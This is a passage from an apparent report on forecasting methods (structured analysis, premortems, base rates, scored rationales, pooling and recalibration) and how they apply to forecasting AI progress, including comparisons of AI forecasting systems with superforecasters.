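Other structured methods may still help, despite the poor results for ACH. In a study of 20 students, a version of ACH that also prompted people to state their premises and question their arguments led to more complete reasoning than ordinary ACH, though nobody showed that it made their conclusions more accurate. Stromer-Galley and colleagues moved further from ACH in 2021 with a web application that gives analysts some freedom in how they work. It has no matrix and lets analysts count supporting evidence, so any success would support structured methods in general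 more than ACH.

### What carries over to AI

None of these trials used forecasts about AI. In the main ones, participants had to identify someone or explain something that had already happened, which is only part of a forecaster's job. A forecaster who works out why a company has delayed a model must still estimate how long the delay will last. The trials also lasted a few hours at most, so they could not show whether a written matrix helps someone learn from mistakes over a year of forecasting.

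A bigger gap is that the researchers usually supplied the hypotheses. In the British trial, the instructions listed all four tribes, and 23 of the 25 analysts using ACH identified all four, as did all 25 of the others. We can learn almost nothing from this about whether ACH would lead a forecaster to think of a government order when everyone else is arguing about chips and safety tests.

Dhami and colleagues (2019) mention one set of experiments that did count the hypotheses people came up with. The participants were 27 junior engineers, and those using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those using two other techniques. But neither of the other techniques is mainly for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison groups may already have known ACH.

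A more useful trial for AI forecasters would describe past events whose causes are now known, disguised so that nobody recognised them, and ask forecasters to list the possible explanations themselves. Half would use ACH and half would spend the same time thinking in their own way. The researchers would then count how many in each group wrote down the true cause. If 20% normally think of it and ACH raises that to 30%, the trial would need almost 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or fewer if each person worked on several cases.

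## Imagining other outcomes before forecasting

Analysts using ACH must list rival explanations, but they get little help thinking of them. Several shorter exercises focus on this step. A forecaster can explain why the opposite might happen, assume that the forecast has already failed and list the causes, or have someone argue against the group. These exercises reliably give people more reasons for doubt. It is less clear that they make probabilities more accurate, because most tests did not compare people's probabilities with what happened.

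### Explaining a different outcome

Considering the opposite means working out how a view one has already reached could be wrong. For example, a forecaster who expects a model by June writes down why it might not arrive until autumn. Someone reading new evidence asks whether they would have found it as convincing if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on the effect of considering opposite possibilities. One examined how people take in new evidence about social issues, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible, perhaps because biased people usually think they are already being fair. Neither experiment tested people's ability to make predictions.

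*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat and colleagues, 1980) comes closer to measuring accuracy because its questions had known answers. Participants chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and stated the probability that they were right. Some also had to list every reason they could think of for and against both answers and rate how strong each reason was. Hirt and Markman count this among the experiments in which considering the other answer reduced overconfidence.

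The exercise also helps reduce *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to any figure they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by a suggested value if they first listed arguments against it. They did not measure whether the estimates became more accurate. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who saw an outdated best score of 35% on Cybench, might have benefited from asking why 35% could be the wrong starting point.

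Hirt and Markman wanted to know whether the alternative has to be the opposite. In May and June 1993 they gave 115 baseball fans information about the seven teams in one division. Some of the fans then had to imagine that the season was over and the Montreal Expos had finished first, and write down any evidence that might explain this or might have let someone anticipate it. Others did this and then repeated the exercise for a second team. Everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win:

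| What the fans explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a credible rival's victory removed the effect of explaining the Expos' victory, but explaining a Marlins victory did not, because they were a new team that nobody expected to win. A forecaster who picks a far-fetched alternative may think the original story has been tested and held up.

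The exercise also brought to mind the Philadelphia Phillies, whom the instructions hadn't mentioned. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, but fans who had explained only an Expos win predicted an average finish of 3.2 for them. Fans who had also explained a win by the Cardinals, the Cubs or a team of their choice predicted about 2.0. In another experiment, on a school football match, explaining a narrow win and then a convincing win *by the same team* was enough to remove the bias. Hirt and Markman think that a plausible second explanation makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than they thought, so they start considering other possibilities.

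The researchers measured people's probability estimates and confidence but did not score their accuracy. The Phillies won the division, so the lower estimates for the Expos turned out to be more accurate, but that is only one season. Explaining an Expos win also had less influence on fans who knew more about baseball, so specialists may gain less from the exercise.

### Premortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how a team runs a *premortem*. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to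 strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team held a premortem on software it was preparing for military planners. A member who had said nothing during the long opening meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. This premortem required little imagination and helped by giving people permission to say what they already knew. A forecaster working alone won't get that benefit.

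Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein says the experiment improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment did not show this. Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons without assessing their quality, so all the extra reasons could have been bad ones.

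In 2010, Veinott, Klein and a third researcher tested the premortem by having 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) described a later experiment on a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence than students who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, showed no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group.

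These experiments measured confidence, and lowering confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. A premortem also resembles Hirt and Markman's task, in which the baseball fans assumed an outcome and explained it. Explaining an Expos win raised the fans' estimate of its probability from 46% to 69%, so explaining a failure will probably make failure seem more likely, even to people whose forecasts were already reasonable.

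The Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, since their 75% forecasts came true about 90% of the time. If a premortem had led them to lower those forecasts to 65%, their expected Brier score on those events would have worsened from about 0.11 to 0.15.

Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 trial, which Collins also describes, came closer to testing whether the reasons were any good. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found that the premortem teams produced more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams also identified more of the serious risks that were missed in that project.

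This is the most encouraging result for premortems, but the teams didn't have to estimate the probability of each risk. A team loses nothing by listing a danger that never occurs, while a forecaster who assigns such dangers too much probability will get a worse score. Project managers can also respond to a risk by changing the plan. An outside forecaster who foresees a chip shortage at a company can only change the forecast or decide what to watch for.

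### Arguing against the group

A *devil's advocate* is a group member assigned to argue against the group's preferred conclusion, whatever that member really thinks. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether sincerity matters. In the experiment, as described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered a compensation case with what they believed were other people, but the researchers had scripted the others' arguments. Each participant favoured low compensation and learned that two others agreed. In some groups a third person argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. This person's arguments were the same either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

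People who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. A follow-up experiment counted and rated the solutions people proposed, and those who heard sincere dissent again did better. Neither experiment measured accuracy. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, but that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

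A devil's advocate may still be better than some other ways of staging a disagreement. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the method with *dialectical inquiry*, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing assumptions. Across 25 groups working on a complicated planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish. The researchers rated the plans and assumptions but did not score any predictions.

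A forecasting team that agrees on a probability of 85% would do better to find someone who actually believes it is 50% than to appoint a member as devil's advocate. If the team can't find anyone, the devil's advocate should at least have to name a rival outcome and give it a probability, because it is easy to criticise a forecast without committing to another one.

### Training people to look for contrary evidence

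People have to remember to use these exercises, and they are least likely to remember when a story already seems convincing. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training could make the habit last. They offered business students in Paris a video game in which players look for a missing neighbour and get feedback on their biased decisions. The game teaches players to look for evidence that would count against a hypothesis. For example, to find out whether honey made a cake turn out well, they should bake it again without honey.

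The students had to decide in an ordinary class whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The class took place within seven weeks of the game, with no mention of it. The case is modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another shows the temperatures of races without a failure. The students have to compare the two graphs to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

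In the study by Sellier and colleagues, 72.2% of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. (The paper describes trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these figures give a fall of 19%.) Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 instead of 2.07, but not significantly more arguments against it. They were also slightly less confident in their decisions.

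The students had picked their own training dates, so the two groups might have differed from the start. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the training could have caused that. The difference in choices remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores, and it was larger among the 50 students who played within a day of the case. It is less certain that the effect lasts. Among the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, close enough to 72% that the gap could be chance.

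The right answer was also the cautious one, which is a bigger problem for forecasters because a game that merely made students more timid would have produced the same improvement. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the result, but someone can become less willing to gamble without becoming less confident. A fairer test would include a second case in which the worrying evidence turns out to be weak and the team should race.

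### When imagining outcomes inflates them

Imagining a rival story helps when it leads a forecaster to lower the probability of an outcome they had rated too likely. It makes the forecast worse if they raise the probability of the new outcome without lowering any others. After Tetlock's scenario exercises, for example, the probabilities that experts gave to Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

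Imagining other outcomes is more likely to help when the forecaster has one favourite story, the alternative is plausible, and rating one as more likely means rating the other as less likely. Hirt and Markman's football question used a scale from a certain win for one team to a certain win for the other, so nobody could rate both teams' chances highly. Forecasters are more likely to inflate their probabilities when they imagine many outcomes in detail and judge each one separately, which encourages the unpacking effect.

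Explaining a second team brought estimates back to the level of the baseball fans who explained nothing, but that level may also have been too high. Those fans gave the Expos a 46% chance but ranked the Phillies slightly higher on average. If they thought the Phillies were at least as likely to win, the two teams would have taken up at least 92%, leaving at most 8% for the other five, four of which the fans considered reasonable contenders. Hirt and Markman asked for a probability only for the Expos, so nobody can check the total.

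Writing all the probabilities in one list that must add up to 100% prevents this kind of inflation. The outcomes have to exclude one another and cover every possibility, which usually means including "something else". Forecasters can then raise one probability only by lowering another, so they have to compare the outcomes to decide which to lower. People skip this comparison when they judge each story on its own.

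Probabilities that add up to 100% can still be badly divided among the outcomes. If a forecaster lists four reasons for a late release and only one line for a release on time, they can easily assign too much probability to the four reasons. It is safer to estimate the total probability of a late release first, then divide it among the reasons.

### A forecast that FrontierMath will stall

Suppose it is January 2025, and a forecaster thinks scores on FrontierMath are about to stall. OpenAI has just reported about 25% for o3, and the forecaster's story is that o3 solved the easier problems and the rest are far too hard. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that the best score will still be below 30% at the end of the year.

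Following Hirt and Markman's instructions, the forecaster imagines that the year is over and the best score is 45%, then explains how that happened. "AI has surprised people before" is not much of an explanation. It doesn't say what would push the score up, and it would fit any result. A useful counter-story needs three things:

- **A mechanism.** OpenAI announced o3 only three months after releasing o1, and both models improve by reasoning at length. If companies can keep improving this method, the next models should solve problems that o3 could not.
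- **A clue that would distinguish it.** The launch of another reasoning model would not be enough, because companies would launch one in either case. A better clue is a new model that beats o3 on FrontierMath by at least five points under the same test conditions.
- **A date.** The clue should appear by 30 June. Without a deadline, the forecaster could keep believing the counter-story all year while nothing happened.

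The forecaster now judges three possible results separately, and their probabilities add up to 120%. Dividing each by 1.2 would fix the total, but would also cut the chance of a stall to 46% just because the other outcomes had become vivid. The forecaster instead decides that the 25% for a score above 50% has the weakest support, because the score would have to roughly double in a year. Lowering that probability to 10% and the chance of a stall to 50% brings the total to 100%.

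The forecaster also estimates how probable the clue is in each case: 15% if the final score is below 30%, 60% if it is between 30% and 50%, and 90% if it is higher. Bayes' rule then gives the forecasts for 30 June in advance:

| Best score at the end of 2025 | Judged separately | Judged together | If the clue appears by 30 June | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 55% | 50% | 19% | 71% |
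| 30% to 50% | 40% | 40% | 59% | 27% |
| Above 50% | 25% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Total | 120% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The counter-story lowered the forecast only from 60% to 50% in January. Checking for the clue in June could change the forecast much more, in either direction, and the forecaster has already committed to how they will interpret its absence.

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so revising the forecast in January would have improved the forecaster's Brier score from 0.36 to 0.25. This isn't evidence that the exercise works, because the example was invented after the result was known. Testing the exercise would require many forecasters and many benchmarks whose results aren't yet known.

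## Base rates and the written reasons of accurate forecasters

The forecaster who expected FrontierMath scores to stall began with a 60% chance based directly on a story about hard problems. A base rate is meant to be a safer starting point.

For example, in June 2019, forecasters in a US government tournament had to say whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range by the end of September. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) compares two of the answers. One forecaster wrote that when Kim Jong Un feels ignored, he goes to great lengths to get attention. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

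The first answer gives a motive but not how often that motive leads to a launch. The second is closer to a base rate, although the forecaster still has to decide how far back to count. The count is zero if it starts in 2018 but at least one if it starts in 2017.

### Choosing a comparison class

A forecaster should first define the outcome and the deadline, then write down a rule for which past cases belong in the comparison class, and only then look up how those cases ended. People who collect cases from memory mostly remember the dramatic ones, since delays that ended on schedule rarely make the news.

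If the reference class is small and the outcome never occurred in it, a common correction is to add one imaginary case with the outcome and one without. A record of 0 in 8 then becomes 1 in 10, which is a safer forecast than zero.

The base rate must also cover the same length of time as the question. If the risk is steady, an event with a 20% chance of happening within a year has about a 5% chance of happening within three months. According to *Better forecasting*, a summary of research on the US tournaments, ordinary forecasters give much the same probability whether the deadline is six months away or twelve, while better forecasters take the difference into account.

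*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows how much a base rate can depend on the reference class. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, apparently without asking how common such weapons were. Eight of the world's 194 countries, or 4%, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Adding chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 26 countries, or 13%. In the Middle East, the figure was three of 18 countries, or 17%.

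An analyst would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 45 to get from 17% to 90%, or about 209 to get there from 4%. Either ratio would have been a reason to look harder at the evidence. But none of these classes accounts for Iraq's own history. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a class of countries that had done so would presumably give a much higher rate.

### One delay with two base rates

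Anthropic has said it will start pretraining its next model in January 2027. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that pretraining starts by the end of that month, and finds two sets of past cases (the numbers are invented). In the first set, AI companies announced a date for their own next project and kept to it in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. In the second, technology companies paused a project until they had finished some security work, and restarted on time in 3 of 10 cases, or 30%.

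Anthropic's delay belongs in both sets. A forecaster who thinks it is a routine gap between training runs will choose the first set, and one who believes Amodei will choose the second, because security work can overrun. Each can then present the result as a neutral base rate, even though their choice of causal story has already moved the forecast by 50 points.

It is better to calculate both rates and state how likely each story is. If the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the start really depends on finishing the security work, the combined forecast is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80%, or 50%. Anyone who disagrees can then see whether the dispute is about Anthropic's reasons or about the past cases.

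The 30% is also uncertain, because a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce 3 cases in 10. The forecaster could add cases by including every late software project, but those would resemble Anthropic's situation less.

The forecaster then adjusts for the case at hand, using only facts that the reference class doesn't already reflect. The 30% already accounts for the tendency of security work to overrun, but a report in December that Anthropic had finished the work early would be new information. If such a report is twice as likely when the company is going to start on time as when it isn't, it raises the forecast from 50% to 67%.

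Many successful forecasters look for the base rate first and the details second. *Better forecasting* describes the best people in the US tournaments as working this way. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in one of RAND's small tournaments, also describes starting with historical data. The order probably matters because a number suggested by a vivid story can anchor the forecast.

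### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project, the university team that won the US tournament of 2011 to 2015, tested whether people could learn such habits quickly. It randomly assigned volunteers to a short course or none, then scored their forecasts on 100 to 150 questions each year. Chang and colleagues report that the course was meant to take no more than an hour.

The training had two versions in the first year. Probability training covered comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and common biases. Scenario training taught people to make their probabilities add up, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and think through the best and worst cases. It closely resembled the training intelligence analysts already received.

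The project added up the squared errors for all the possible answers, so always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.50 instead of 0.25. These are the averages for people working alone:

| Year | Training | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
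| 3 | Probability and political reasoning | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Probability and political reasoning | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is a good result for an hour's work. But the tie in the first year counts against the idea that base rates were responsible, because people who learned to look for causes and imagine scenarios improved just as much as people who learned about comparison classes.

It also contrasts with Tetlock's scenario exercises, which made experts less accurate. One possible reason is that the project's scenario training began with the rule that probabilities must add up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts badly broke. Both courses also warned people about biases, and the comparison group took no course, so the benefit could have come from something the courses shared. The project merged them after the first year, so the later results don't show their separate effects.

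Chang and colleagues found that some of the gain from training in the first and third years came from the extra effort of making more forecasts per question. Someone who returns to a question can take account of later news. In the third year, trained people averaged 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained people.

They also counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. In the first year, that left 152 untrained people, 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training. If the groups started at about the same size, more of the trained people dropped out, and those who stayed may have been keener.

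In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten taught principles they had used in each explanation. Using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better scores. Reviewing past mistakes was associated with worse scores, probably because people do that after a bad forecast.

### Do accurate forecasters mention comparison classes?

The boxes forecasters tick may not match what they write. Karvetski and colleagues built a computer model that recognised comparison classes from words such as "last", "average" and "highest", and ran it on the written explanations. The model's results had a correlation of only 0.29 with the forecasters' ticks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The model's results also predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.15 for the ticks.

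Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, those who used comparison classes more often tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the correlation was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the text the researchers measured. The correlation for acknowledging considerations that pointed in different directions was 0.28.

The larger figure may slightly overstate how much comparison classes help, because the Good Judgment data mix people who worked alone with teams of superforecasters. The superforecasters used comparison classes more, but they also had talented teammates to correct them.

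A model that looks for particular words can easily miss a comparison phrased in an unusual way. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rate each explanation for sixty patterns of reasoning, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present. They studied 55,463 forecasts on yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project, each paired with the forecaster's first explanation of at least ten words.

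It found causal reasoning in 77% of the explanations and statistical reasoning, which includes the use of comparison classes, in only 19%. The definition of causal reasoning was fairly demanding. A forecaster had to identify a cause, work it into the forecast and show knowledge of how the situation worked, though a partial attempt was enough for a rating of 1. Speculation and gut feeling counted as separate patterns.

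Karvetski and colleagues then combined the ratings into a single score, using a regression that weights the patterns that best predict accuracy and drops those that add little. They tested the score on questions or forecasters not used to set the weights. They measured a single forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by average performance against other people over a season.

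The score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy among forecasts and 26% among forecasters. Luck keeps the correlation for single forecasts low, but much of that luck averages out over a season.

The score was better at finding weak forecasts than strong ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. In the lowest group, the average Brier score was 0.13 worse than the recent crowd's, and in the third-lowest it was 0.04 worse. Across the middle three groups the improvement was 0.01, and across the top three it was 0.02. An editor could use such a score to reject careless forecasts, but it would be little help in choosing between two careful ones.

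Forecasters' past accuracy is still more informative than their written explanations. In a test across seasons, accuracy in the previous season correlated at 0.70 with current accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the score from the explanations. The explanations are most useful when a forecaster has no record, as is true of many people who publish forecasts about AI.

### Which reasons went with accuracy

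Forecasters who oversimplified complicated situations or took only the inside view tended to be less accurate. For individual forecasts, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of inaccuracy. The best sign of accuracy, for both forecasts and forecasters, was that the probability matched the explanation. Even a reader who knows nothing about the subject can spot the error when someone calls an event very unlikely and then gives it a 40% probability.

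Causal reasoning had a much less clear relationship with accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues did not predict whether it would help or hurt, though they expected a blend of causal and statistical reasoning to help. Both belong to the analytical group, in which no pattern correlated negatively with accuracy. But the combined score for forecasters gave causal reasoning a small negative weight of −0.010, compared with −0.036 for oversimplifying, and excluded the blend.

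A pattern can have a negative weight without a negative correlation, because its weight reflects what it adds after accounting for the other patterns. For example, explanations that identify a cause may also tend to be concrete, and concrete explanations were associated with accuracy. Statistical reasoning is hard to judge for the same reason. Its weight was only 0.001, but it is nearly the opposite of taking only the inside view, so the regression could attribute most of their shared association with accuracy to either one.

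These results give little evidence that causal reasoning is harmful in itself. They are more worrying for a forecaster who has one simple causal story and no precedents.

Some of the weights have more to do with the tournament than with good reasoning. Agreeing with a teammate had the third-largest positive weight for forecasters, probably because people in teams were more accurate. Part of the 0.51 may therefore reflect who was on a team.

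GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it might also have included the questions' outcomes. A judge who knows that a forecast failed can easily find the reasoning simplistic. To check this, the researchers applied the score, with the same weights, to a separate study whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so hindsight cannot explain most of the result.

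### Why long explanations impress people

During the tournament's final season, other forecasters had rated some of the explanations for usefulness. Karvetski and colleagues compared those ratings with GPT-4o's on 5,190 explanations, and did the same with the helpfulness ratings from the 2025 study. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, GPT-4o score | 0.23 | 0.50 |
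| Good Judgment Project, human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2025 study, GPT-4o score | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2025 study, human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The human raters strongly favoured longer explanations. In the Good Judgment data, their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with explanation length (measured as the square root of the word count), but length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. Better forecasters tended to write somewhat more, so length does give some information about a person's accuracy. The raters also paid almost no attention to extreme confidence once other features were taken into account.

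The Good Judgment comparison was not quite fair to the human raters, because they saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. GPT-4o's most useful clue was whether the two matched. In the 2025 study, people were slightly better than GPT-4o at judging single forecasts, although their ratings again correlated most strongly with length.

The preference for length is a reason for readers of AI forecasts to be cautious. They are likely to find a detailed account of why a company will delay its next model more useful than a two-line note about how often such delays happen, even if the note comes with the better forecast.

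### Can better reasons make forecasts better?

The evidence so far doesn't show that using comparison classes makes forecasters more accurate, since careful people may be both more accurate and more likely to use them. Written explanations are also an imperfect record of thought. Half of those in the main sample were 35 words or shorter, and people can choose a number first and justify it afterwards.

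The project's random assignment allows a partial test. Karvetski and colleagues studied 413 people who were new in the second, third or fourth season, about half of whom had received probability training. The trained newcomers used more statistical reasoning and more facts than the untrained ones, and more often combined statistics with causes, but their accuracy was practically the same. With groups of this size, the result doesn't rule out an accuracy gain of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

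This contradicts the earlier training results less than it seems to. When Chang and colleagues separated new forecasters from returning ones, the newcomers' gains were 10%, 3% and 7% in those three years, and none was statistically significant. Returning forecasters gained 13% in the second year and 9% in the third, perhaps because they had taken a course before and had more practice. The clearest evidence that training helps beginners comes from the first year, which the newer analysis leaves out.

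Rewarding people for good explanations did not improve accuracy much either. In the fourth year, the project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. In Karvetski and colleagues' 2022 study, trained people working alone under this rule wrote an average of 62 words, compared with 46 for those not under it, but were no more accurate. Across the whole dataset, the researchers estimated a weak positive effect. An organisation that required every AI forecast to cite a base rate would probably get more base rates, but its forecasts might not improve.

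All the Good Judgment questions were about geopolitics between 2011 and 2015. Forecasters can calculate base rates from the long histories of governments and armies, but past rates have sometimes been a very poor guide to AI progress. Superforecasters mention comparison classes more than other people do, yet in the 2022 tournament they gave lower probabilities than subject experts did to all four of the AI results that later occurred.

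The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects written explanations, so researchers could score them in the same way once the panel's questions resolve. They would first need to split the category of statistical reasoning, which covers both counting how often something has happened and extending a trend. Those two methods can lead to very different forecasts on the Millennium problems.

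## Pooled forecasts and AI forecasting systems

Rewarding forecasters for better explanations barely improved their accuracy. Another approach is to correct an individual's or a group's numerical forecasts afterwards, without trying to change the reasoning behind them.

### Making one person's probabilities add up

Suppose a forecaster gives a company's next model a 50% chance of coming out between January and March, 30% between April and June, 30% between July and September, and 20% later or never. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%.

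*Coherentization* changes a person's probabilities as little as possible so that they obey the rules of probability. The usual measure of change is the sum of the squared adjustments. Taking all 30 points off the first period would cost 0.3², or 0.09. Taking 7.5 points off each of the four costs 4 × 0.075², or 0.0225, and no other way of removing 30 points costs less. The result is 42.5%, 22.5%, 22.5% and 12.5%. (If the subtraction would make a probability negative, it becomes zero and the others absorb the rest.)

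This correction never makes the score worse. If the score is the sum of the squared errors for all four answers, the original forecast scores 0.47 if the model comes out by March, and the corrected one scores 0.4475. The improvement is the same 0.0225 whichever answer turns out to be right. Dividing each number by 1.3, which looks more natural, cuts the first probability to 38.5%, and a release by March would then score 0.51. Division scores better than subtraction if the model comes out later, because it lowers the probability of the forecaster's favourite answer by more.

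The guaranteed gain is small because forecasters cannot tell from the arithmetic which probability is wrong. If an exciting story about an early launch had raised the first probability from 20% to 50%, the correction should lower that probability by the full 30 points.

### Averaging, weighting and recalibrating

Coherentizing the British analysts' estimates in the tribes exercise and then averaging them cut their errors by 61%. Averaging helps because people's separate mistakes partly cancel. A pool can also give more weight to people with good records. *Recalibration* then corrects a consistent bias in the pooled forecast, such as too much caution.

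*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) applied these steps to 694,442 Good Judgment Project forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions. The pool used the most recent 72% of the forecasts on each question. It weighted each forecast by the product of two scores between 0.1 and 1, one for the person's past accuracy and one for how often they had updated on that question. The final step raised the odds of the average to the power of 1.5, which moves the average away from 50%.

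If the most accurate forecaster says 80%, the least accurate says 30%, and they update equally often, the plain average is 55%. Giving the least accurate forecaster a tenth of the weight raises the average to 75%, and recalibration then raises it to 84%.

Recalibration makes sense if the forecasters know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each then forecasts 75%, so their average is also 75%, but someone who had both clues would multiply the ratios and forecast 90%. If both had found the same clue, 75% would be right and recalibration would make the pooled forecast overconfident.

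Martin compared the pool with two kinds of statistical model, Bayesian networks and logistic regression, which predicted outcomes from individual forecasts. Each was scored on its chance of ranking a random case that resolved "yes" above a random case that resolved "no", so guessing would score 0.5. The pool scored 0.985, the best Bayesian network 0.940 and the best logistic regression 0.839.

The pool would have scored 0.985 without recalibration, because raising the odds to a power never changes the order of the forecasts, so this result does not show that recalibration helped. The rival models were also at a disadvantage, because they used the distance between a forecast and the pool but not its direction. If a forecast was 60% and the distance was 20 points, the pool could have been at 40% or 80%.

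Better evidence for recalibration comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of its research, reports that fitting a correction to AI systems' forecasts improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

### When everyone believes the same story

Suppose a group is forecasting a benchmark score, and a shared story makes everyone 20 points too low. Each person also has an individual error, unrelated to anyone else's, that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected squared error of the average of *n* people is

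20² + 15²/n

The expected squared error is 625 for one forecaster, 422.5 for ten and about 402 for a hundred. The typical error therefore falls from 25 points to just over 20, and adding more people cannot bring it below 20. In the AI Digest survey, which 345 people answered, the median Cybench forecast was 20 points too low.

Finding people who don't believe the story helps much more. If 20 of the hundred have only their individual errors, the shared error in the average falls to 16 points and the expected squared error to about 258.

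Recalibration can remove a shared error that recurs. A group whose forecasts had been about 20 points too low on dozens of similar benchmarks could reasonably add 20 points to its next forecast. But if the group is misled by a story about why one company delayed one model, it has no such record from which to estimate a correction.

### How close AI forecasting systems are to the best people

An AI forecasting system is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides its research (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Alexander asked a system made by FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

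Nobody can score these answers until 2040, and their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. FutureSearch's system justified its 7% partly with a chain of steps that would all have to succeed, including one project's plans for new treatments, but colds could also become rarer in some other way.

The main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

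The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, the gap between superforecasters and several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had become too small to distinguish from chance. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

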